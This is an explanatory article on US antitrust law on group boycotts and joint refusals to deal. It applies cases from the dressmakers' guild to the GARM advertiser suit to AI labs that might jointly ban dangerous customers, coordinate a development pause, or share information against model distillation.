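# Group boycott law and joint refusals to deal by AI companies

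## How US antitrust law treats joint refusals to deal

A joint refusal to deal, or group boycott, is an agreement between two or more firms not to do business with a third party, or to do so only on set terms. US courts have been suspicious of such agreements for more than a century, and for part of that time condemned them almost automatically under antitrust law, which protects competition between businesses. The leading cases concern dresses, household appliances and office supplies. These cases now matter to AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, because several labs may want to shut out the same person. For example, three labs might discover that one customer has used their models to plan cyberattacks, and need to know whether they may agree never to serve that customer again.

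Any one of the three may ban the customer on its own, which is called a unilateral refusal to deal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the 1890 statute at the root of US antitrust law, prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy in restraint of trade, and each of those requires at least two parties. In *United States v. Colgate* (1919), a case about a soap maker that would not sell to dealers who undercut its suggested prices, the Supreme Court confirmed that a seller may choose its customers freely if it isn't trying to create or maintain a monopoly. A firm with monopoly power has somewhat less freedom, because Section 2 covers monopolization by a single firm. The law treats joint refusals differently. Theodore St. Antoine's short reference article *Boycott* quotes the Court's view in a 1914 case about lumber dealers that a harmless act may become "a public wrong when done by many acting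 in concert".

Much therefore depends on whether there was an agreement, which can be hard to prove. In *Honey Bum, LLC v. Fashion Nova, Inc*, Judge Milan Smith (2023) set out the test used by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court whose territory includes California. Parallel conduct is not enough, even when each firm knows what the others are doing. The plaintiff needs either direct evidence of an agreement or "plus factors", circumstances that tend to rule out independent action. One plus factor is an action that would benefit a firm only if its competitors did the same. Communications between the firms can also count if they go beyond ordinary business and trade-association contact. Three labs that each close the account after reading the same news report have not made an agreement, but they probably have if their security teams decide together on a call to close it.

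Even then, the agreement is illegal only if it restrains trade unreasonably. Courts judge most agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits to competition. They usually define a market and ask whether the defendants have market power in it, meaning the ability to raise prices or exclude rivals without losing so much business that doing so is unprofitable. They also ask whether a less restrictive arrangement would have brought the same benefits. Courts skip this analysis for types of agreement that are illegal per se, such as price fixing among competitors, and condemn them without inquiring into their actual effects or the reasons for them. As Smith explained, judges keep the per se category for restraints that always or almost always restrict competition and reduce output.

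The choice between the two tests matters more because the excluded party can sue. The Justice Department enforces the Sherman Act, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can challenge the same conduct as an unfair method of competition, but a banned customer does not have to wait for either agency. Section 4 of the Clayton Act of 1914 lets anyone injured in their business or property by an antitrust violation recover three times their damages. Section 16 allows private suits for an injunction. In *Wm. Filene's Sons Co. v. Fashion Originators' Guild*, Judge Brewster (1936) heard a retailer's request for an injunction against an association of dress manufacturers.

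### Boycotts and output restrictions

An agreement among the three labs not to release any model above a certain level of capability is an output restriction, meaning an agreement among competitors to make, develop or release less than they otherwise would. Unlike a boycott, such as a joint ban on one customer, an output restriction need not have a target, since everybody who would have bought the missing product goes without it. Less supply tends to mean higher prices, so courts distrust output restrictions for the same reason they distrust price-fixing. A bare agreement of this kind between competitors is ordinarily illegal per se.

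In one exception, the Supreme Court in 1984 applied the rule of reason to limits that the National Collegiate Athletic Association, the governing body of US college sport, had placed on televised football. The limits plainly restricted output, but teams in a league must agree on some restraints to have a product at all. The two sorts of agreement can also overlap, as they would if the labs jointly refused to serve a whole industry and so sold less overall. The distinction still matters in practice, because firms accused of a boycott have argued that they had not restricted output, a defence the Supreme Court rejected in 1941.

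### The dressmakers' boycott

American dress designers in the 1930s had no copyright or patent protection. Other manufacturers copied their new styles and usually sold the copies for less, which the designers called "style piracy". Their trade body, the Fashion Originators' Guild of America, organised a response, which Justice Hugo Black (1941) described when the case reached the Supreme Court. Members registered their designs with a bureau. The Guild sent shoppers into stores to look for copies and ran trial and appeal tribunals to decide whether a dress was a copy. It listed uncooperative retailers on red cards and cooperative ones on white cards, then sent both to the manufacturers so that they knew whom to refuse. It audited its members' books and fined those who broke the rules, for instance by selling to a red-carded shop. One fine was $1,500, with a warning that the next would be $5,000.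 About 12,000 retailers signed agreements to cooperate, more than half of them only because of the threat.

The threat worked because of the Guild's size. In 1936 its 176 garment makers made over 38% of US sales of women's garments wholesaling at $6.75 or more, and over 60% of sales of those wholesaling at $10.75 or more, so most shops had to stock some of their dresses. Textile firms affiliated with the Guild added to the pressure by agreeing to sell cloth only to garment makers who had promised to supply only cooperating retailers.

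The FTC ordered the Guild to stop, and the Guild appealed. It argued that the FTC had not found any price-fixing, any limit on production or any decline in quality. Black replied that the antitrust laws forbid more than those three things. The Guild also wanted to prove that its scheme was reasonable and necessary to protect manufacturers, workers, retailers and consumers from the harm done by copying. The FTC had declined to hear much of that evidence, and the Court saw no error in this. Good reasons for the boycott were irrelevant, just as it is irrelevant in a price-fixing case whether the prices are reasonable.

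The Guild's more appealing argument was that the copyists were wrongdoers and it was only defending its members' rights. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this in *Fashion Originators' Guild of America v. FTC* (1941). According to the decision's official summary, state law determines whether copying a dress is a tort, a civil wrong for which the victim can sue, but even if every state treated it as one, competitors would not be entitled to combine to suppress it. Judge Learned Hand, who had ruled against the Guild in the appeals court, thought that firms could boycott in self-defence against a crime, a tort or a breach of contract. He condemned the Guild because copying a dress already on public sale was none of these. The Supreme Court ruled out that defence. It objected that the Guild had set itself up as a private government, with its own rules, courts and punishments.

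Robert Merges, a scholar of intellectual property, criticized the decision in 1996, arguing that the Court should have asked whether the Guild protected designers at lower cost than a formal property right would have. An older remark by the Court may also leave a little room for joint refusals. In *United States v. American Livestock Commission Co.* (1929), the justices suggested in passing that a joint refusal would be lawful if it were only a refusal to take part in illegal conduct. That reasoning would not cover every boycott of a lawbreaker, because refusing to help with a crime is narrower than refusing all business with a criminal. A lab that closes an account refuses the customer's harmless requests as well as the harmful ones.

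### The rule at its strictest

Klor's was a San Francisco shop that sold radios, televisions and refrigerators next door to a branch of the department-store chain Broadway-Hale. Klor's sued for treble damages, alleging that Broadway-Hale had used its buying power to bring ten manufacturers, including General Electric and RCA, and their distributors into a conspiracy with the chain and with one another. According to Klor's, the suppliers had agreed to refuse its orders, or else to charge it more than other shops and impose much worse terms. The defendants did not dispute these allegations. They argued that the public had lost nothing, and submitted evidence that hundreds of other shops sold competing appliances, some within a few blocks. The trial judge called the dispute a "purely private quarrel" and dismissed the case, and the appeals court agreed.

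Justice Black, again writing for the Court, reversed the lower court's decision in *Klor's v. Broadway-Hale Stores* (1959). He wrote that group boycotts had long been forbidden, even if they were reasonable in the circumstances or had no effect on prices, production or quality. The Court had banned them even when they lowered prices. It did not matter that Klor's was too small for its ruin to affect the economy, because monopoly can grow by eliminating small merchants one at a time. The lower court had relied on an earlier decision that seemed to require an effect on market prices. Black distinguished that case because the defendant was a labour union and the Act was aimed mainly at combinations with commercial objectives.

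Read literally, *Klor's* would decide the question against the three labs. They are commercial firms, and it would not help them that the customer was unimportant or that their reasons were sound. But the defendants in *Klor's* argued only that nobody other than Klor's was hurt. They offered no business reason for cutting the store off, so the Court had no good reason to weigh when it condemned the boycott.

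### The stationers' cooperative

In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery & Printing* (1985), the U.S. Supreme Court admitted that this area of law had "not been free of confusion". The case is still the main authority on when a boycott is illegal per se. Northwest was a buying cooperative of about 100 office-supply retailers. Non-members could buy from it at the same price as members, but members effectively paid less because they received a share of the profits as a year-end rebate. Pacific, a member since 1958, sold both retail and wholesale. In 1974 the cooperative prohibited members from doing both but let Pacific stay. Pacific changed hands in 1977, and the new owners did not formally tell the cooperative's directors, which apparently broke another rule. The members voted to expel Pacific in 1978.

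They gave Pacific no explanation, notice or hearing. Pacific believed the real reason was its wholesale business. Northwest said it was Pacific's failure to report a change of ownership, and the minutes of the directors' meeting did not show which was true. The only sign of loss in the record was the rebate, about $10,000 in Pacific's last year as a member.

Pacific based its case on the lack of a hearing, and the Ninth Circuit agreed. The argument came from *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), in which the Exchange had ordered its members to cut their private wire connections with a non-member broker without telling the broker why. The Court treated the cut-off as a per se violation unless federal securities law excused it, and held that securities law excused the Exchange's policing only where the Exchange acted fairly. Fair procedure was thus a condition of antitrust immunity, and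 Northwest had no comparable immunity. The statute in its case only allowed cooperatives to pay rebates without breaking the rules on price discrimination.

The lack of a hearing therefore could not make an otherwise lawful expulsion illegal, just as holding one could not have made a per se illegal expulsion lawful. The dressmakers lost even though they had a two-tier system of tribunals. For the same reason, AI labs that jointly ban a customer would not resolve the antitrust question by offering notice and a right of appeal, though there may be other good reasons to offer them.

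Justice William Brennan, who wrote the opinion, looked instead at what the earlier per se cases had in common. They had generally involved efforts to disadvantage competitors by refusing to deal with them or getting suppliers or customers to refuse. Often the boycott cut off access to a supply, facility or market the target needed to compete, such as the Associated Press's news reports or a seal of approval for a gas burner. The boycotting firms frequently dominated the market, and there was generally no plausible argument that the practice would improve efficiency and make markets more competitive.

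Expulsion from a buying cooperative did not fit this pattern. Joint purchasing and warehousing let small retailers cut their costs and compete with larger ones. A cooperative needs rules, and requiring members to disclose changes of ownership could help it monitor their creditworthiness. The Court saw no basis for presuming harm to competition unless Northwest had market power or exclusive access to something essential, and Pacific had alleged neither. If the stated reason was a pretext for punishing a rival wholesaler, that would be more troubling, but the rule of reason would still apply. The Court sent the case back to the appeals court for review under that standard.

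Pacific could still buy from Northwest, only without the rebate, so arguably nobody had refused to deal with it. In a footnote, the Court said that a joint refusal to deal on substantially equal terms could be enough, and might even be illegal per se if it put a competitor at a severe disadvantage. Labs that agreed to leave a rival's account open but to slow it down or charge it more might therefore still be engaging in an illegal boycott.

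The features are indicators rather than requirements. The U.S. Supreme Court said that a joint refusal "need not necessarily possess" all of them to merit per se treatment. But it also required the plaintiff to first show that the refusal is of a kind likely to harm competition. In a case against a buying cooperative, the plaintiff must show that the cooperative has market power or controls something that competitors need. Otherwise, the per se rule does not apply.

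### How courts apply the rule now

The U.S. Supreme Court narrowed the rule further in *NYNEX Corp. et al. v. Discon, Inc* (1998). Discon removed obsolete equipment for New York Telephone until the telephone company's purchasing affiliate gave the work to AT&T Technologies. According to Discon, the new supplier charged more and returned part of the money in a year-end rebate, while regulators, deceived about the true cost, let New York Telephone pass the higher price on to its customers. Discon said it lost the work because it refused to join the scheme. Justice Stephen Breyer wrote for a unanimous Court that even this arrangement was not a per se boycott, because the per se rule covers only horizontal agreements, those between firms that compete at the same level of a market. This agreement was vertical, between a buyer and its supplier, so Discon had to prove harm to competition itself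 and not just to Discon.

In *NYNEX v. Discon*, Justice Breyer worried that a wider per se rule would turn cases of nepotism or personal pique into suits for treble damages. The Court left *Klor's* in place because the appliance suppliers in that case competed with one another and had agreed among themselves. *NYNEX* would help a single lab that arranged with its cloud provider to drop a customer, but it does little for three competing labs that agree to drop one.

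The Ninth Circuit applied these rules in a dispute over the Golden Globe Awards. Two entertainment journalists, Kjersti Flaa and Rosa Gamazo Robbins, had tried for years to join the association of 85 journalists that ran the awards. It admitted one new member in 2018 and none in 2019, and film studios gave its members interviews that outsiders could not get. The two journalists called this a boycott of the members' potential competitors. Judge Eric Miller (2022), in *Flaa v. Hollywood Foreign Press Association*, found none of the features from the stationers' case. The studios controlled access to the stars, and nobody alleged that the association had pressed them to turn others away. The association had no market power, since only about half its members were active and many other people reported on Hollywood. It also had plausible reasons to be selective, because a small body of experts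 might make for a better award. The lack of market power was enough to defeat the claim under the rule of reason as well.

Miller called the features "indicia" and wrote that the presence of some or all of them could justify the per se rule. Yet the court would have hesitated to apply that rule even if the association had held market power or controlled an essential resource, because per se condemnation is proper only where there is no plausible efficiency reason. On this reading, the features carry unequal weight, and a plausible argument that the exclusion makes a market work better is nearly enough by itself to take a case out of the per se category. Some of this caution is probably specific to clubs and professional associations, whose admission rules courts are reluctant to rewrite, so it may not fully extend to a blacklist shared by three competitors.

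Miller also repeated a point from *FTC v. Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986) that may help the labs more. Courts have mostly limited the per se rule to cases where firms with market power cut off a supplier or customer to discourage it from trading with one of their rivals. A customer whom the labs ban for planning cyberattacks is not a competitor, and the ban is not meant to deprive a competitor of suppliers or customers. If the customer were building a rival model, the labs' conduct would look much more like the dressmakers'.

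The *Honey Bum* decision followed a few months later. Fashion Nova, a large clothing retailer, believed that the smaller Honey Bum had copied its business model, and it told its vendors to stop supplying Honey Bum or lose its business. More than thirty complied. Smith sorted the case law into three tracks. A "naked" boycott, in which competitors agree to shut out a firm solely to disadvantage it, is illegal per se. A modified per se rule applies where a boycott shares some or all of the features of the stationers' case, most readily when a joint venture or trade association organises it. Everything else falls under the rule of reason. Under the modified rule, the plaintiff still has to develop the facts about market power and justification almost as fully as in a rule of reason case.

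Honey Bum relied entirely on its claim of a naked boycott, and it lost because it could not show that the vendors had agreed with one another. Each vendor had its own reason to keep the bigger buyer, whatever the others did. Honey Bum showed that employees had moved from one vendor to another and that one vendor knew others were under the same pressure, but neither fact amounted to an agreement. Three labs that had expressly agreed on a ban could not use this defence. They would have to explain what the ban was for, and the court would have to decide whether antitrust law recognises preventing harm to outsiders as a justification.

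## Whether safety can justify a joint refusal

The argument against a safety defence is that the rule of reason counts only benefits to competition in an agreement's favour, and protecting the public from a dangerous product or customer is a different kind of benefit. Labs that agreed to shut someone out therefore could not defend themselves by proving that the agreement made people safer. They would also find it harder to avoid the per se rule, because a boycott usually avoids that rule through a plausible claim that the exclusion makes a market work better.

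### The engineers and the dentists

The main authority on this argument is a case about the National Society of Professional Engineers, whose ethics code prohibited competitive bidding. The First Amendment Encyclopedia explains that members could not quote a price until a client had hired them. When the Justice Department sued, the Society argued that engineers who had to underbid one another would do worse work and endanger the public.

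In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected the Society's argument that competitive bidding would endanger public safety, without deciding whether it was true. Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for the Court, explained that a court applying the rule of reason asks whether a restraint promotes or suppresses competition. Whether competition is good for an industry is a question for Congress, which answered it in the Sherman Act. Stevens called the Society's defence "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". He also refused to make an exception for dangerous work. Cars, drugs, food and aircraft parts can all cause serious harm if made carelessly, and he thought exempting every such industry would amount to repealing the statute.

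Quinn (1980), in *The United States Supreme Court Decision*, pointed out that the ruling did not require individual engineers to bid and only stopped the Society from prohibiting bids. According to Vile (2009), in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States (1978)*, Justice Harry Blackmun agreed with the result but worried that part of the opinion left too little "elbowroom" for professional services.

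Eight years later, the Court applied the same reasoning to a joint refusal. Dental insurers wanted to pay only for the cheapest adequate treatment, so they asked dentists to submit x-rays with claims to check what each patient needed. In 1976 some Indiana dentists formed the Indiana Federation of Dentists and adopted a rule against submitting x-rays. The Federation had fewer than 100 members, but they included nearly all the dental specialists around the town of Anderson and about two-thirds of the dentists around Lafayette. Insurers there had to check claims in more expensive ways, such as visiting the dentist's office.

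The Federation said it was protecting patients, because insurers relying on x-rays might misjudge the care someone needed. The FTC found no evidence that this would lead to inadequate treatment. There was some evidence of another motive. In 1974 one of the Federation's future founders had said of the dispute with insurers that "the name of the game is money". In *Federal Trade Commission v. Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986), the Court unanimously sided with the FTC under the rule of reason, even though the agency had not defined a market or shown that the refusal made dental care more expensive. Justice Byron White wrote that the patient-care argument failed in law as well as in fact. It depended on the assumption that customers who got the information they wanted would make dangerous choices with it, and the Court had already rejected similar reasoning in the engineers' case.

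White may have gone further than he needed to. In a brief published by the Department of Justice, the government had told the justices that they did not have to decide how antitrust law should treat claims about the quality of care, because the dentists had offered no facts to support their claim. A defendant with good evidence could try to distinguish the case on that ground. The Federation also claimed that Indiana's own policy opposed giving x-rays to insurers. White replied that private collusion in line with a state's policy is immune from antitrust law only if the state actually supervises it. Citing the dressmakers' case, he added that competitors may not collude to prevent a practice merely because it may be unlawful.

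### Whether other benefits can count

The Supreme Court has shown no sign of relaxing the rule that only benefits to competition count. In *NCAA v. Alston* (2021), the National Collegiate Athletic Association defended its limits on what colleges could give their athletes, partly by arguing that it served educational rather than commercial purposes. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote for a unanimous Court that the Court had regularly refused to excuse restraints because of their social aims, and that the association should take that argument to Congress.

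The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, has been more accommodating. For years the American Medical Association told doctors that it was unethical to associate professionally with chiropractors, whom it considered unscientific. Chiropractors sued over what was in effect a boycott. In *Wilk v. American Medical Association* (1983), the Seventh Circuit allowed a defence based on patient care if the Association could show that it was genuinely concerned about scientific method in treating patients, that this concern was objectively reasonable and the dominant motive for the boycott, and that no less restrictive measure would have addressed it. The Association eventually lost because it could not prove that its concern had been reasonable or that a less restrictive approach, such as public education, would have failed.

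*Wilk* is probably the most useful precedent for labs that want to raise a safety defence to a boycott claim. But it binds only federal courts in Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, and it is hard to reconcile with the Supreme Court's decision three years later in *FTC v. Indiana Federation of Dentists*. A lab sued in California could cite *Wilk*, but the court would not have to follow it.

### Safety as a benefit to competition

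Labs would do better to argue that safety is a benefit to competition. Stevens listed safety alongside quality and durability among the things that improve when buyers can choose between offers. If a joint rule makes a product safer in a way that buyers value and that no firm could have achieved alone, the added safety could count in the agreement's favour like any other improvement. The labs might say, for example, that banks would buy more AI services if they trusted that the same models were not helping criminals break into their networks.

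Many victims of a cyberattack have never bought anything from an AI lab, and the Supreme Court has not settled whether gains to people outside a market can offset harm to competition inside it. The labs would also have to explain why they need an agreement, given that each can ban the attacker on its own. If the reason is that a rival would otherwise take the business, the labs are complaining about competition for that customer, which is close to what the engineers did. Their case would be stronger if no single lab could see enough of the attacker's activity to recognise it, but that would be a reason to share information and would not obviously require a promise to impose the same ban.

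The labs might also compare themselves to the college football teams in *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), which had to agree on some rules to have a product. Stevens, again writing for the Court, gave as examples the size of the field, the number of players and how much physical violence to allow. Such rules help to create the game, but the disputed limits on broadcasts protected ticket sales. The association escaped the per se rule but still lost. One of its defences was that unlimited broadcasts would keep fans away from the stadiums. Stevens took this as a fear that live games could not compete with televised ones, and he rejected it by citing the engineers' case.

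AI labs already sell their models without any joint ban, so they can hardly claim that the product depends on one. They might instead argue that the market would not survive a catastrophe, because customers would leave or governments would shut it down. That could be true, but a court would want evidence, and the engineers could have made a similar prediction about their own market after a bridge collapse.

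### Safety standards and refusals to deal

Competitors cooperate on safety when they set standards, and courts generally accept this. Trade associations test products and award seals of approval, and buyers rely on the results because they can't easily run the tests themselves.

In *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961), the maker of a ceramic gas burner alleged that its product was worthless to customers because utilities refused to supply gas for it without the American Gas Association's seal of approval. The association, whose members included gas utilities and burner manufacturers, had twice declined to approve the burner. The maker alleged that the tests were not objective, that competing manufacturers influenced them, and that its burner was safer than some the association had approved. The lower courts dismissed the suit because they saw no harm to the public at large. The Supreme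 Court reinstated it in a short unsigned opinion that relied on *Klor's*. The case had not reached trial, so the Court assumed that the allegations were true.

The Fifth Circuit reached a different result in *Consolidated Metal Products v. American Petroleum Institute* (1988). The plaintiff made a new kind of sucker rod, a part that drives the pump in an oil well, and sued the Institute for failing to certify it promptly. But oil companies were free to buy uncertified rods, and the Institute had not pressed them to refuse. The court held that an association may evaluate products without committing a per se violation, even if a manufacturer dislikes the outcome, so long as it does not constrain others to follow its advice. The manufacturer also lost under the rule of reason.

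An association can still be liable if its members rig the process. *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) concerned the National Electrical Code, a set of model safety rules that many states and cities adopt as law. Indian Head wanted the code to approve its plastic conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires. Steel conduit makers recruited 230 people to join the association behind the code and vote against the proposal, which failed by four votes. A jury found for Indian Head. The steel makers argued on appeal mainly that their campaign amounted to petitioning government, which antitrust law protects, but the Supreme Court rejected that defence.

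Justice Brennan explained in *Allied Tube* that a product standard is implicitly an agreement not to make, distribute or buy certain products. Most lower courts nevertheless judged standards under the rule of reason. Brennan thought safety standards could greatly benefit competition if they rested on objective expert judgement and the procedures kept members with a financial interest from biasing the result.

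Competitors may therefore say which products they consider safe, but they take a much greater risk if they promise one another not to deal with whatever fails the test. AI labs could, for example, publish a common standard for screening customers who want help with research on dangerous viruses, and each lab could then decide for itself what to do about an applicant who fell short. If the labs all promised to turn that applicant away, they would be in much the same position as the gas utilities. But if every lab followed the standard every time, the effect might be the same as if they had promised to, and a rejected customer would try to prove that they had.

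### Whether catastrophic AI risk is different

None of these cases involved a danger on the scale that some people expect from advanced AI. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) considers whether a danger that large could change the legal answer. The paper is about a coordinated pause in AI development, and was written after the AI lab Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if its leading competitors verifiably did so too. Such a pause is an output restriction rather than a boycott, but the labs would need the same safety justification for either.

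Felstead thinks there "may be merit" in the view that frontier AI is different in kind. The risks are catastrophic and diffuse, and would fall largely on people who are not parties to any transaction. A court might therefore be more lenient towards a pause if outsiders monitored it and only a failed safety evaluation could trigger it.

His doubts are more substantial. Even under the rule of reason, he is not sure a court would accept safety as a justification, given how the engineers' case came out. He expects judges to resist the idea that competition is too dangerous for one industry. Besides the chance of eventually winning, a lab's lawyers have to consider years of litigation, possible treble damages, follow-on class actions, and state attorneys general, who can sue even if the federal agencies do not.

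The point about outsiders is a good one, because competition tends to improve safety only where the people at risk can switch to another seller. But people who drive over a bridge did not hire the engineer who designed it, and the danger to them did not change the Court's decision. The remaining argument is the size of the possible harm. Stevens refused to exempt dangerous industries, which left no obvious room for an exception based on size. He was thinking of defective cars and aircraft parts, though, and a judge who believed that a model could kill millions might look for a way around his opinion.

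The design of an agreement also affects the legal risk. Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which developers test models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses work on it and the others pause work on similar models until they have dealt with the danger. Felstead sees little legal risk if each lab decides for itself whether to pause, even under public pressure. A formal agreement among the labs could be illegal per se. Separate contracts between each lab and a shared auditor would be easier to defend, but one firm's failed test would still hold back another firm's products. The commitments, notices and checks that make a pause effective are also evidence that the labs agreed to restrain trade. The same would be true of a shared list of banned customers if the labs checked that everyone was enforcing it.

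### The advertisers' boycott of X

A case now on appeal involves safety in a looser sense. The World Federation of Advertisers' initiative, the Global Alliance for Responsible Media (GARM), set "brand safety" standards to help companies keep their ads away from content such as hate speech. X Corp., Elon Musk's social media company, sued the Federation and several large advertisers in 2024, accusing them of an illegal boycott. According to MLex's *X Corp. says advertisers can't dodge US group boycott claims* (2025), X argued that GARM's rules required members to consent in advance to acting together. The advertisers said each had made its own decision. Techdirt's *Turns Out That Advertisers Not Wanting To Fund Neo-Nazi-Adjacent Content*, a commentary that firmly supports the advertisers, cited an exhibit in which GARM's head told an advertiser that such decisions were "completely within the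 sphere of each member".

Judge Jane Boyle dismissed the suit on 26 March 2026. Reuters' *Judge dismisses lawsuit by Musk's X Corp accusing advertisers of illegal boycott* (2026) reports that she did so because X had not shown any harm under federal antitrust law. Private plaintiffs must prove "antitrust injury", a loss that results from whatever makes the conduct anticompetitive. In passages that Techdirt quotes, Boyle noted that X had not alleged that a rival platform was behind the boycott, or that the advertisers wanted to shut out competing advertisers. She saw GARM as no more than the customers themselves deciding not to deal. Because she dismissed the case on this ground, she did not have to decide whether brand safety could justify a boycott.

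The Federation settled with X on 29 July, according to Claims Journal's *X, World Federation of Advertisers Settle Litigation Over GARM Dispute* (2026). MediaPost's *WFA, X Settle GARM Suit* (2026) reported a pledge not to restart GARM, which had closed within days of the lawsuit. The Federation lost the programme even though it had won in court, which supports Felstead's point about the cost of litigation.

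In August, the Justice Department backed X's appeal in its case against ten advertisers (MediaPost, *DOJ Backs Musk Push To Revive Case Against Advertisers*, 2026). The department had already filed a brief in a suit accusing news organisations of colluding with social media platforms to censor rivals. In it, the department argued that antitrust law can apply to competition between viewpoints (Koenig, *Suppressing Rival Views Can Break Antitrust Laws, DOJ Says*, 2025).

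In *Brief for Amicus Curiae, Professor John Yun in Support of Appellant*, the law professor John Yun (2026) argues that Boyle was wrong to require that X's competitors be involved. He notes that in the engineers' and dentists' cases, the harm fell directly on the defendants' trading partners. The comparison is imperfect because government agencies brought both cases and did not have to prove antitrust injury. The American Antitrust Institute's *AAI Urges Fifth Circuit to Clarify Antitrust Injury Doctrine* supports neither side but also faults the ruling. The Institute argues that Boyle should have assumed the boycott was illegal and asked whether X's losses flowed from the reduction in competition. Under that approach, X has alleged enough injury, though it might still fail to show that the boycott harmed competition.

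By early November 2026, the advertisers had asked the Fifth Circuit to uphold the dismissal, according to Law360's *Brands Urge 5th Circ. Not To Revive X's Ad Boycott Suit*, and the appeal was still pending. If they win, the decision may help AI labs less than it helps advertisers. Boyle described the central question as whether the conduct had harmed consumers, and a customer banned by several labs is a buyer, whereas X was a seller that had lost its buyers.

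## Applying the law to AI companies that exclude others together

A customer that loses its accounts at three AI labs in the same week will suspect that the labs acted together, but Section 1 applies only if they agreed to refuse to deal with it. Labs have good reason to talk to one another about dangerous customers, because someone who loses an account at one lab can open one at another the same day. Their liability under Section 1 depends largely on how far those conversations can go before a court treats them as an agreement.

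### Warnings about bad customers

Cement manufacturers in the 1910s had trouble with contractors who over-ordered. A contractor bidding for a road or a building could reserve all the cement for the job at a price that might fall but would not rise, and had no obligation to take any of it. Some contractors reserved the full amount from several manufacturers at once, so that when prices rose they could collect far more cheap cement than the job needed.

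In 1916 the manufacturers formed an association to protect themselves. Members reported each of these contracts, and the association sent "checkers" to find out how much cement each job really required. It also circulated, without comment, a monthly list of customers whose accounts were at least two months overdue. In 1920 it found 1,392 padded contracts with an excess of more than 3.5 million barrels, and the manufacturers cancelled about 2 million of those barrels.

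The government sued, arguing that the association's activities controlled prices and production. Justice Harlan Fiske Stone (1925), in *Cement Manufacturers Protective Ass'n v. United States*, found nothing unlawful in them, though three justices dissented. The government had not alleged that members agreed to refuse the excess cement or deny anyone credit. Each member could act on the information or ignore it, and it made no difference that most sellers would naturally refuse once they knew the facts. Stone also relied on the fact that the contractors were defrauding the sellers. His reasoning therefore applies well to a warning about a customer who has lied to a lab about its identity, but poorly to a warning about one who is merely unprofitable.

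The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia, took the same approach in a case where the competitors had allegedly communicated more. Factory 2-U, a discount clothing chain with more than 200 stores, depended on finance companies called factors, which took on the risk that a shop would not pay its suppliers. If the factors turned a shop down, garment makers typically could not sell to it. Factory 2-U's sales were falling, and its bankruptcy trustee alleged that the factors had discussed the chain in at least 27 phone calls, telling one another what credit limits they had set and whether they were declining its orders. The trustee called this price-fixing and an illegal boycott.

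Judge Joseph Greenaway (2011), in *Burtch v. Milberg Factors, Inc*, upheld the dismissal. The trustee argued that the factors had gone further than the cement makers by sharing their plans as well as past events. Greenaway replied that the test was whether the exchange had led to an agreement, and the trustee could not say which factors had made one, or when or where. The factors also hadn't behaved alike. In July 2003 one was refusing all but small orders, and six days later another was willing to extend credit. They had no obvious motive to conspire either, because losing a retailer meant less business for all of them.

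Labs that warn each other about a would-be hacker are in a similar position, since each gives up a paying customer. If the customer is building a rival model, however, all the labs gain from excluding it, and a judge would more readily believe that they had agreed to do so. Greenaway distinguished credit information from prices, which competitors rarely discuss for any innocent reason. Labs that talk about a malware author should not go on to discuss subscription prices or release dates.

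### The subscribers' lawsuit

Labs can also create evidence of an agreement in public. On 18 September 2026, four paying AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. Their case, *Buist v. Anthropic*, alleges an output restriction rather than a boycott: they claim the four companies agreed to slow the improvement of their models, so that subscribers would pay the same price for a worse product than competition would have produced.

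Levine (2026) describes the events behind the claim in *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for industry-wide coordination on the pace of AI progress. Musk wrote "Dario is right" within about an hour. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also endorsed the essay, and the subscribers say Altman committed OpenAI to the first step of the plan. On 15 September, OpenAI's policy chief confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

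*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) notes that the complaint relies on public statements and press reports, including the companies' remarks about antitrust law, and cites no internal documents or confidential witnesses. Amodei had written that some safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver. The subscribers treat this as proof that the companies understood they were coordinating, and they treat Altman's reply that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption as proof of intent.

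The complaint gives names and dates, so it is more specific than the one in *Burtch*. But executives who agree in public that the industry should slow down have not necessarily promised each other to do it. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) quotes Altman as saying that OpenAI did not need an exemption "to begin the work of providing this confidence". That remark is ambiguous too, and does not amount to a promise to hold back a model. The subscribers also concede that any slowdown has not yet affected the products they buy.

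The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). As of 3 October, none of the defendants had responded to the complaint. Their responses were due in mid-October, and the court had scheduled the first case conference for 23 December.

A banned customer could build a boycott case in the same way. Suppose one lab announced that it had cut off a company and urged its competitors to do the same, and within hours they did, while their chief executives posted their approval. The company's complaint could cite the announcement as a public proposal and the competitors' responses as public acceptances.

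### Cooperation against distillation

The labs' best-known cooperation against outsiders targets adversarial distillation, the practice of querying another company's model at scale, against its terms, to train a model that copies its abilities. Semafor's *US AI firms team up in bid to counter Chinese ‘distillation’* (2026) reported in April that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information to detect this practice. They share it through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members also include Amazon, Meta and Microsoft.

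Sharing helps because each company sees only part of a distillation campaign. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* lists information they could usefully pool, such as the network origins and behaviour patterns of suspicious accounts. But it quotes testimony by the Forum's director, Chris Meserole, that antitrust law had made members cautious about even discussing how to identify distillation. He said they "have not had a conversation about how to counter it".

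The cement decision suggests that the labs could be bolder about detection, since pooling the signs of a distillation campaign is much like sending checkers to building sites. Their caution about countermeasures is easier to understand, because the most obvious countermeasure is for every lab to cut off the same companies, which compete with the labs.

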